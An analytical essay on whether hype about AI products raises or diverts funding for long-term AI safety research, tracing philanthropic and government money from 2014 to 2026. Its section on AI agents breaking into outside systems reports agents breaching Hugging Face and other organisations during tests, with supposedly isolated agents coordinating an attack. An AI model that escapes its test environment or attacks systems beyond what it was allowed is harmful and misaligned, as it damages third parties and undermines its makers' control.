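# Does hype about narrow AI help or hurt funding for long-term AI safety research?

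## The question, the terms and the three ways to measure an effect

Long-term AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems much more capable than today's under control and acting as people intend, including related governance work. The worry behind the field is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines until they far surpass people, and he thought a good outcome depended on the machine being docile. Little of the research produces anything to sell, so it depends on money from donors, governments and companies. Meanwhile, more ordinary AI products have become a very large business, whose leaders raise money on promises as well as results. People disagree about whether those promises bring money to long-term safety or draw it away.

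### Narrow, general and in between

Narrow AI is built for one task or a limited range of tasks, such as playing Go or recognising images. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would reason and act across many domains about as well as people do, and superintelligence would far outperform humans in nearly all intellectual work. Early promises of general machine intelligence failed, and interest and funding fell sharply in what became known as an AI winter. This is part of why most AI researchers settled on narrow systems, since they could make steady progress on smaller problems.

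Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, are hard to classify as either narrow AI or AGI. A single model can draft a letter, translate it and write computer code, though its makers did not build it specifically for any of those tasks. Researchers coined the term "foundation models" for such systems. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, took the new term as a sign of how far the field had come to treat scale as the main way to make progress. Thais also pointed out that scientists have no agreed definition of AGI. Without one, no test can settle whether a given model is narrow AI or AGI.

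In 2016, a person excited about a Go program was excited only about narrow AI. Today, a company that sells a chatbot may also present it as a step towards AGI, so an investor who buys the company's shares is investing in both the current product and the prospect of AGI. The most workable reading of "hype about narrow AI" is therefore hype about the AI products now on sale, however broad their abilities.

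There is still a reason to keep the two stories apart. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguished ordinary hype, which is short-lived because people soon find out whether the technology works, from "deep hype", whose promises are too distant and vague to check now. Promoters of a vague technology can recover from failure much more easily than promoters of a narrowly defined one, such as insulin, because they can rename it or change its purpose. On this account, customers can test AI products but cannot yet test the promise of AGI, so a bad year for products need not end belief in AGI.

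Present-harms research deals with damage done by AI now in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. Writers often call such problems "near-term" and set them against the "long-term" problems of far more advanced systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the pair of labels runs together four separate choices:

- whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones;
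- whether to study immediate effects on society or distant ones;
- whether to prefer well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- whether to study harms of every size or only extreme ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree. A researcher might ask whether unfair algorithms already in use could entrench inequalities for generations. That project concerns both present-day technology and very long-run effects, but someone adding up grants has to put it in one category or the other. Two people could therefore reach different totals for "safety" from the same list, even if both were honest. The two-way split is still usable for tracking money, mainly because some funders use it to decide what to fund. Prunkl and Whittlestone cited the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, which explicitly gave priority to risks from advanced AI.

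### Hype and justified excitement

The kind of hype that matters for funding is a public promise about a technology that goes beyond the evidence for it. Thais counts a claim about an AI system as supported only if it follows from mathematical theory or reproducible experiments, holds outside the original experiment, and describes the result precisely. By that standard, a high score on a multiple-choice test does not support the claim that the model understands language, only that it scored highly on that test. The 2026 paper *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* also stresses wording, arguing that verbs such as "think" and "understand" encourage audiences to infer abilities that the systems lack.

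Real achievements are often overstated. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a program that played Go better than any person, which was impressive in itself. Thais objected to the researchers' description of the program as working "without human knowledge", since people who understood the game's mechanics and goals had built it. By contrast, Elon Musk was mostly making a promise when he said in 2015 that self-driving was "almost" a solved problem, a statement he repeatedly had to walk back or qualify. The AI boom of 2018 was largely like the Go case, because it rested on things that programs could actually do.

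*Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (Intemann, 2022) defines hype as exaggeration of the good sides of science that undermines the goals of science communication in a given setting, so calling something hype always rests partly on values. A sentence that would be harmless at a conference might be hype in a share prospectus.

The distinction affects what we can conclude from funding figures. A donor who starts giving to safety research because programs have visibly improved would have given even without exaggerated press releases, so hype did not cause the donation. But funding records show only that a donor gave during a boom, and most of the available evidence covers the boom as a whole, without separating the justified part from the exaggerated part.

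### What a promise does to money

Sociologists have studied this for other technologies in a field called the sociology of expectations, which looks at how pictures of future technology shape what people do now. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), the central argument of *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is that promising a technology creates the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. For example, an entrepreneur says that machines will soon do some job, investors provide money because of that claim, the entrepreneur uses the money to hire able people, and their presence makes the claim seem less rash.

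The promise also creates obligations, because funders turn a general hope into specific milestones and check progress against them. Promoters who succeed gain more support, while those who fall short must explain why, lower their claims or lose backers. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) describes how people who have made bold claims can become locked into delivering on them, which makes it hard for them to admit or share information against the plan.

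Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue even though nobody has yet shown that the product is useful. Long-term safety research is in much the same position, and it may stay there longer, because its supporters hope to make a kind of machine safe before anyone builds it. A donor who pays for work on controlling superintelligence must believe that superintelligence could arrive. AI executives spread that belief for their own reasons. Safety researchers therefore have an awkward interest in people believing claims that many of the researchers want toned down.

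Bareis and colleagues report a study by Züger and co-workers, who used interviews and case studies to examine public-interest AI projects, meaning projects that put the needs of society first. The people running them gained support and a sense of community from AI hype, but they also kept a critical distance from it and saw a risk of unreliable funding. These projects are not safety research, and the study covered too few of them to show how common this experience is, but it does show that the same organisation can see both benefits and risks in hype.

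### The two claims

The optimistic claim is that commercial success in AI brings money to long-term safety research. It shows ministers and donors that AI is improving, which makes superintelligence seem less like fiction and more worth planning for. Sales pay for compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems), compute makes the systems more capable, and more capable systems give safety researchers something real to experiment on. The boom also makes founders, employees and investors rich, and some of them give money away. Companies hire safety researchers themselves because they need products that behave as intended. None of these people has to care about superintelligence at the start. On this view, money keeps reaching the people who study it as long as products sell and compute grows. If the AI industry were poor, their field would be small and few people would listen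 to them.

Even Thais, a critic of hype, wrote that talk of imminent AGI had helped make AI safety and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) increasingly popular, and that companies in the area had attracted massive sums. Thais gave no figures, though, and a company that raises money in the name of safety may spend most of it on building models.

The pessimistic argument, by contrast, is that funds and researchers are limited, so prioritizing one question delays work on another, and hype determines which questions seem worth asking. Thais described a loop in which large models score well on standard tests, the scores attract investment, and the investment pays for more large models and more excited claims. Some kinds of work lose out as a result. For example, researchers put their effort into explaining opaque models after the fact and neglect models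 that people could interpret directly. Applied to long-term safety, the argument is that money will go to making this year's products behave well, while problems that only a superintelligent system would pose will be underfunded because no customer has encountered them yet.

Thais complained instead that AGI rhetoric draws large sums to safety while organisations working on present harms receive relatively little. So "hype misdirects money" can mean either that long-term safety gains at the expense of present-harms research, or that work on today's products gains at the expense of long-term safety. Both could be true at once. Some safety researchers deny that present-harms and long-term work compete for money at all.

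Belsunces Gonçalves went further and treated safety funding as part of the hype, arguing that venture capitalists present themselves as stewards of humanity's long-term survival by backing projects that claim to safeguard it, including AI safety. This plausibly explains why some investors like the subject, but the argument rests on statements and documents by leading figures in AGI. Such a motive also does not show that the research it pays for is bad or that the money would otherwise have gone somewhere better.

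### Total, ratio and division

Philanthropists, governments and companies pay for most of this research. Philanthropists and their foundations can back a question that no customer or voter has raised. Governments pay through research agencies and public institutes, and ministers have to justify the spending. Companies employ their own safety researchers and also support academics. Thais noted that private money dominates AI research and that many leading university researchers receive substantial support from technology firms. A boom can change a donor's wealth, a minister's priorities or a firm's need for a reliable product, and there is no reason to expect these changes to happen together.

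Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Optimists usually look at the total spent on safety. People worried about the speed of AI development will care more about the ratio of safety spending to all AI spending. Those who complain that money is misdirected are concerned with how it is divided among research questions. An invented example, in millions of dollars, shows how much these three measures can diverge.

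| | At the start | Five years later, with a boom | Five years later, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI as a whole | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Spending on long-term safety | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Safety as a share of AI spending | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Safety money for the control of superintelligence | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Its share of safety money | 60% | 30% | 60% |

With the boom, safety spending triples. Spending on AI grows fivefold over the same years, so the ratio of safety spending to AI spending falls from 1.0% to 0.6%. Funding for work on controlling superintelligence rises from 6 million to 9 million, but its share of safety spending halves because most of the new safety money goes to questions closer to current products.

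Which of these numbers matters most depends on what safety research is like. If the main problems are conceptual, the total matters most, because a group of twenty people needs roughly the same budget however many data centres others build. If each new generation of models brings new dangers that somebody has to find and fix before the next one arrives, safety work has to keep pace and the ratio matters more. The ratio also depends on what counts as "spending on AI". Including buildings and chips for serving customers makes the denominator much larger. Comparing safety spending with capability research alone, meaning work intended to make AI systems able to do more, gives a higher and arguably fairer figure.

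Nobody can observe the figures in the last column of the table. Counterfactual funding is money that would not have gone to safety without the boom. In the example it comes to 10 million, because the total rose by 20 million and half of that rise would have happened anyway. Funding for work on controlling superintelligence rose by 3 million over the five years but still ended 3 million lower than it would have been without the boom. These results depend on the invented figures in the last column. If safety spending without a boom had reached only 12 million, with 7 million of it for work on superintelligence, the same boom would have raised both amounts.

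A rise in safety funding during a boom is weak evidence that the boom caused it, because real technical progress could independently excite investors and alarm safety donors at the same time. Investment can also cause hype. Hendrix (2026) observed in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that investment on the present scale both requires hype and compounds it. Some funders also chose their priorities before the boom. Open Philanthropy had publicly made advanced AI a priority by 2020, before ChatGPT made language models a mass-market product, so the later boom cannot explain that choice, though it may have changed how much money there was to give.

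A donor's dated account of why they began giving is better evidence than a chart of rising funding. So is an abrupt change in a government's budget soon after a product launch, if nothing else at the time could explain it. Comparing grants for other catastrophic risks that the same donors support, such as engineered pandemics, would also help. If those grants grew just as quickly over the same years, excitement about AI would explain much less of the growth in safety funding.

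## How visible AI successes bring in new donors and governments

In the simplest version of the optimistic claim, a program does something most people thought was years away, and advanced AI begins to seem closer. Journalists and officials take notice and look for someone who can explain what might go wrong. They find the small group of people who were already worried, and a donor or a minister listens to them and commits money.

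Any of these steps can fail. People may admire a game-playing program without concluding anything about superintelligence. Press coverage may make people who worry about it look foolish. A minister who admires the technology may decide to subsidise it and do nothing about its dangers. A success may also have changed little for a donor who was already giving. The most convincing case would be a new funder who names a particular success as the reason for giving.

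### From image recognition to AlphaGo

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the computing industry to invest in neural networks, but it brought almost no money to safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, lists no grants between 2005 and 2012. Its coverage of those years is thin, so it probably misses some small donations. Even in 2014, the whole field spent only about $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Nearly all of that went to two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

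Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. That summer Nick Bostrom, who directed a research institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that people might be unable to control a machine much more capable than they are. Elon Musk publicly recommended it in August. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which produced an open letter. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million that year, and it awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round of grants, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

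Musk is the clearest early example of a new donor, and DeepMind's progress and the argument in *Superintelligence* probably both influenced him. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, so he knew more about its progress than a newspaper reader would. *Superintelligence* gave readers a reason to see that progress as dangerous. AI Impacts dated the field's growth from the book's publication and did not mention the sale of DeepMind. Since the sale and the publication happened within months of each other, nobody can fully separate their effects.

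DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and spending on AI safety doubled that year, from $3.28 million to $6.56 million. However, funders had committed much of the extra money before the match. University grants take months to reach researchers, and AI Impacts assumed that people with Future of Life Institute grants spent none of the money in 2015, 37% in 2016 and the rest later. On that schedule, they spent about $2.4 million of the first $6.5 million in 2016, when the field's total spending rose by $3.3 million.

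Part of the growth also came from higher salaries. Several researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which could raise a researcher's recorded cost about tenfold but might make little difference to how much safety research they did.

The other large funder of 2016 was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An article from that October, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), linked the group's growing commitment to its leader Holden Karnofsky's conclusion that AI risk was a serious issue. Open Philanthropy had already given $1.19 million in 2015, so AlphaGo did not make it a donor, though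 it may have made the larger grant easier to approve.

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the safety researcher Krakovna (2018) wrote that much of the money for long-term AI safety came from people and organisations with a particular interest in advanced AI, naming Musk and Open Philanthropy. She also thought that press attention had seriously harmed the field. Alarmist articles full of references to *The Terminator* had annoyed many AI researchers, some of whom then dismissed the risk without looking at the real arguments. She would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence. Her complaint was mainly about researchers' opinions, not donors, but it is evidence that publicity can make people less willing to listen to those who warn about a risk.

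### Philanthropic money year by year

No data series covers philanthropic spending on AI safety from 2014 to 2026 under one definition. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, adds up grants by the main funders of work on advanced AI but leaves out most academic grants, small donors and company spending. Total giving in its chart rose by about $13 million a year on average. The table combines its figures with those from AI Impacts for the early years and from *A Genealogy of AI Safety* for some of Open Philanthropy's giving.

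The figures from 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Visible events | Estimate for the field | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Sale of DeepMind; *Superintelligence* | 1.75 | – |
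| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | 3.28 | 1.19 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | 6.56 | at least 5.5 |
| 2017 | – | 10.5 (forecast) | 43.2 |
| 2019 | – | about 40 | – |
| 2021 | – | – | 81.7 |
| 2022 | Collapse of FTX; ChatGPT | – | 62.1 (technical work, without evaluations) |
| 2023 | UK taskforce | about 80 (three funders) | 46 (43.4 on the 2022 basis) |
| 2024 | – | – | 168 |
| 2025 | Paris summit | – | 351 |
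| 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents | – | over 1,000 (expected) |

The estimates up to 2017 include some company spending and count money in the year organisations spent it. Most of the later figures count grants in the year a funder made them, even if the money was meant to last several years. This is why Open Philanthropy appears to have given more in 2017 than the entire field spent.

Most of the 2017 jump in Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving came from one grant, $30 million in March to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Without that grant, the 2017 total would have been about $13 million, so the jump is weak evidence of a surge of interest in safety a year after AlphaGo.

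Its recorded grants to technical safety peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and then fell. Figures reproduced on Longterm Wiki put its technical grants at $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, excluding grants for evaluations, which are tests of what models can do. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) compiles a wider set of grants, made by funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. A commenter calculated from the data that grants for long-term risks of all kinds also fell, by 13% from 2022 to 2024.

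The decline after 2022 could hide new giving that ChatGPT inspired, because the field lost a major donor at almost the same time. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. McAleese estimated that the FTX Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August that year. Some recipients then had to return their grants.

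The apparent leap to $168 million in 2024 is also hard to interpret. That figure covers Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and training people for the field, while the figures for 2022 and 2023 came from published grants, and the public database omits some large grants. Part of the leap must come from this change in what the figures count. From 2024 onwards, the organisation describes its own figures the same way each year, and they show its commitments doubling in 2025.

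Some of the largest gifts had little to do with AI's successes. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* connects several donations to MIRI in 2017 with a boom in cryptocurrency prices. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it $4 million. That year the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than any yearly total in the table before 2026. These donors may have been following AI closely, but they had so much to give then because cryptocurrency prices had risen.

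Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants offer a better test of whether AI itself caused the recent growth. They rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, while its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million to $351 million. Both slightly more than doubled, which suggests that the organisation was mostly spending faster on catastrophic risks in general. The test is imperfect, since one reason to worry about engineered pandemics is that AI could help people cause them.

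### Governments after ChatGPT

The best evidence that visible AI successes bring in new funders comes from the UK government. On 24 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. This was about $125 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, and the government had never funded the subject on such a scale. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which began testing advanced models before their release.

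Not all of the £100 million was for long-term safety. McAleese describes the taskforce's work as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, which could also cover systems already in use. Still, ministers probably would not have found such a sum in early 2023 if ChatGPT had not made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. People who had worked on the risks for years could then supply the ideas and the staff. Because ChatGPT was a real achievement, the case shows that a convincing product can increase safety funding, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of exaggerated promises.

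The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, announced a $20 million programme on safe AI systems for 2023 and 2024. A quarter of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Because a donor already committed to AI safety helped bring in the government, the programme is weaker evidence that ChatGPT changed officials' minds.

Donors began moving into AI governance, meaning research on laws, policies and institutions for AI, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes an explosion after ChatGPT and reports that yearly grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But grants nearly tripled in 2022, to $10.3 million, and grew by less than 80% in 2023.

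Governments have become important funders, but philanthropy is now the larger source. The same database supports the claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, though it may never have done so. It lists about $159 million for the UK institute and its taskforce, $74 million for a safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, $36.5 million for Canada's institute and $19.7 million for Australia's. Smaller sums from the United States and the European Union bring the government total to about $339 million across all years. Coefficient Giving has since reported committing $351 million in 2025 alone.

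### From safety to security

A government impressed by AI can also lose interest in safety. If ministers expect AI to bring growth and military strength, they may see caution as an obstacle and worry more about falling behind other countries. Something like this seems to have happened in 2025.

The UK hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit", and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes a shift in its tone from safety towards action and deployment. That month the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

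Excitement about AI is only one possible cause. A new US administration took office in January 2025 and repealed the previous president's order on AI within days, so the election explains the American change at least as well. A new name also doesn't show that funding fell. The UK institute launched its largest programme of alignment grants five months after it dropped the word "Safety" from its name.

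That programme is the Alignment Project, which began on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. By early 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A government institute runs the fund, but the money comes from many sources. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian institutes and several philanthropic funds.

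More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the opening round, and the institute chose 60 of them. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system that would judge how reliable information is without pursuing goals of its own. Another supports economists who study how rules and incentives affect the behaviour of AI systems. Both projects concern much more capable future AI as well as today's products. The number of applications suggests that a lack of money had been holding some researchers back, though it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

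Ministers could support all of this without believing in superintelligence. In its press release for the launch, the UK government described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and argued that solving alignment would help keep Britain competitive. This case largely fits the optimistic claim, since commercial ambition led a government to pay for long-term research. But because the funding depends on the commercial argument, officials could drop the research if businesses adopted AI without it.

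The American programme, AI Forge, has a military purpose. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, developed it with the NSF and works closely with CAISI. Its topics would be familiar to any safety researcher:

- interpretability, which means understanding what happens inside a model;
- control, which means keeping authority over AI systems even if they do not behave as intended;
- adversarial robustness, which means making systems resist deliberate attempts to make them fail.

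According to Granted AI (2026), a company that helps researchers find grants, AI Forge was to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million, for projects of up to one year.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announced the programme, noted that many important problems for national security get too little study because they have no immediate commercial use. This is close to the pessimistic argument about hype, that the market pays for this year's products and neglects harder questions. Here the government responded by funding the neglected questions itself. But an NSF official (2026) hoped that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities", so some of its grants could count as capability research as well as safety research.

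AI Forge also weakens the idea that official interest ended with the change of names in 2025. DARPA's report on the programme (2026) traces it to America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House called for work on interpretability, control and robustness. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the British announcement came a week after that call. Both governments had stopped talking about "safety" but were still prepared to fund part of it under the headings of security, reliability and trust. Research without an obvious use in any of those areas, such as philosophical work on what goals a superintelligence should have, would be less likely to qualify.

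### When AI agents break into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR, which studies the abilities of advanced models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency.

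These incidents could be more persuasive than any product launch. A donor watching AlphaGo had to imagine how a clever program might become dangerous, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had already done something their makers did not want. This could have shown donors that the makers of advanced AI did not fully control it. The incidents could also have made advanced AI seem closer, because earlier systems could not have organised such an attack.

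Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. If its total for 2026 reaches $1 billion, the other eleven months will average about $59 million each.

But the organisation had planned to grow before anyone knew about the attack. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* set the aim of significantly increasing its funding again in 2026, and in September the organisation explained that it had been changing how it worked for the past year and a half, since early 2025. A late-July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projected that the organisation's donations would more than double that year. Funders also need time to assess very large grants, so some of those committed in August were probably under discussion before July. The incidents may have brought decisions forward or made some grants larger, but they cannot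 explain the whole rise.

Coefficient Giving had granted more than $150 million for biosecurity by September 2026, over twice the total for 2025, even though no AI agent had caused a biological emergency. Its AI commitments seem likely to grow somewhat faster, by a factor of nearly three. The AI incidents may have contributed to that faster growth, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

A new prize from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supports, fits the incidents more closely. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes it as a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspectors would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, including models escaping their test environments. Tallinn promised at least $5 million. The July incidents would give a donor reason to want such inspections,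 although the bulletin does not cite them as the motive.

The same fund recommended $63 million of grants in its main round for 2026, roughly double the top of its earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Applications closed in April and the fund published its recommendations at the end of September, so the people deciding had time to react to the news. But $29 million of the total came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor. Without him, the total would have been about $34 million, a little above the top of the estimate.

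Neither government programme can have been a response to the attack. DARPA and the NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June, six weeks before the attack, and the Alignment Project had reached £27 million months earlier. Public budgets also take longer to change than a donor's plans, so any effect on government funding might not appear until 2027.

The commitments of August 2026 were larger in dollars than any that followed an earlier AI success, including the UK's £100 million. But the UK case is stronger evidence that AI successes cause new funding, because it involved a new funder and a sudden change of policy. Most of the August money came from a donor that had supported safety research for more than a decade and was already planning to give much more.

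## How the wealth created by AI companies becomes safety grants

Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, became a billionaire through Facebook years before any language model had paying customers. The optimistic claim also depends on donors who get rich because AI products sell and then spend part of that money on making future AI safe. Until recently such people were rare, and most held shares they could not easily sell.

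That began to change on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, started trading on the stock market. Its seven founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the issue price. By comparison, a Manifund database lists about $3.5 billion in AI safety funding since 2007. But the founders promised the shares to charity in general, and much could change before any of the money pays for safety research.

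### From a customer's payment to a grant

The money starts with customers, whose spending raised Anthropic's revenue from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Based on the revenue they expected later, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at the issue price of $83 a share. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion, so investors were paying about $43 per dollar of that revenue.

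A thirteenfold rise in revenue is real and would justify a high price for almost any company. The rest of the price depends on future sales. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's pre-listing filing, the company's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. An investor who believes in that plan is paying partly for a promise nobody can check. So when a founder gives shares away, no one can say how much of the gift's value came from working products and how much from hype.

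The increase in value goes to shareholders, mainly founders, staff and outside investors. Suppose an engineer who joined Anthropic early pledges 1,000 shares to charity. The company matches pledges from longer-serving staff three to one, so it adds 3,000 shares, and at the issue price the 4,000 shares are worth $332,000. She cannot hand them over at once. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explained that the lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell, lasts up to 180 days for most holders. In the spring of 2027 she moves the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she can recommend grants at any time. The fund sells the shares. She has never assessed a research proposal, so she looks for an adviser. A safety organisation might receive the money in 2028.

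Money can be lost or delayed at almost every step. The engineer might change her mind or prefer a malaria charity, or the share price might fall before she can give. The law does not require donor-advised funds to pay out anything in a given year, so she can put off making grants. Even if she wants to fund safety research, she may not find an organisation that can use the money well.

An outside investor's shares can also fail to reach charity if the investor's company goes bankrupt. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, invested early in Anthropic through his companies, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. After FTX failed, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake to repay creditors. If FTX had survived, those shares might have paid for many years of safety grants.

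Some employees could sell shares before the listing. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares held by current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion, about a twenty-fourth of its value at the listing. Anyone who sold then to donate had much less to give than a colleague who waited, but the recipients of the donations could start work more than a year earlier, which matters if dangerous systems may arrive soon.

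### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund, which runs an open platform for grants, keeps a running list of safety funders. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from its 1 November 2026 edition. The totals are simple sums of the rows.

| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna (Facebook) | 409 | 1,000 |
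| OpenAI Foundation | A stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn (Skype), joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
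| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | – | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations, and money left by the fund it replaced | 1.2 | 4 |
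| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

The table shows giving more than tripling in a year, but the true increase is probably smaller because much of the 2026 column consists of plans. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since removed. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit, and its causes include animal welfare. Astralis had raised a little over $60 million of its $100 million by August. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first eighteen months, possibly some of it in 2025.

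The figures for Coefficient Giving cover more than AI. Manifund got $409 million for 2025 by adding together two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks of all kinds, so its total is higher than the $351 million Coefficient Giving reported for AI safety. The $1 billion for 2026 also covers all catastrophic risks, including at least $150 million for biosecurity, so the part for AI is unlikely to be much above $850 million.

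Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. The Transformative AI Fund's predecessor put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks this double counting makes little difference to the overall picture, which is plausible given the size of the largest rows.

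The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures. In June 2026 the foundation was preparing more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had published no list of recipients by 1 November. AI resilience also includes defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, and work on AI's effects on young people. If we count only the $130 million and subtract $150 million for biosecurity from Coefficient Giving's figure, the 2026 total falls to about $1.58 billion, which is still nearly three times the 2025 figure.

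Some announced money never arrives. The Navigation Fund, a foundation created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

### Old fortunes and new ones

Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 78% of the 2025 total. Their main funders, Moskovitz and Tallinn, made their first fortunes from Facebook and Skype respectively. AI has probably added to both fortunes. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The value of any Meta shares Moskovitz still owns from Facebook now also depends partly on AI, because Meta spends so much on it. Still, both men could have paid for a great deal of safety research without the AI boom.

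The OpenAI Foundation is the only funder in the table whose wealth clearly comes from an AI company alone. It accounts for none of the 2025 total and about 13% of the 2026 total. A few of Longview's clients, or donors to the smaller funds, may also have made their money in AI, so the share from AI wealth could be higher. But up to the end of 2025, little safety funding could be traced to new AI fortunes, and the idea that the boom would pay for safety by making people rich was still mostly a forecast.

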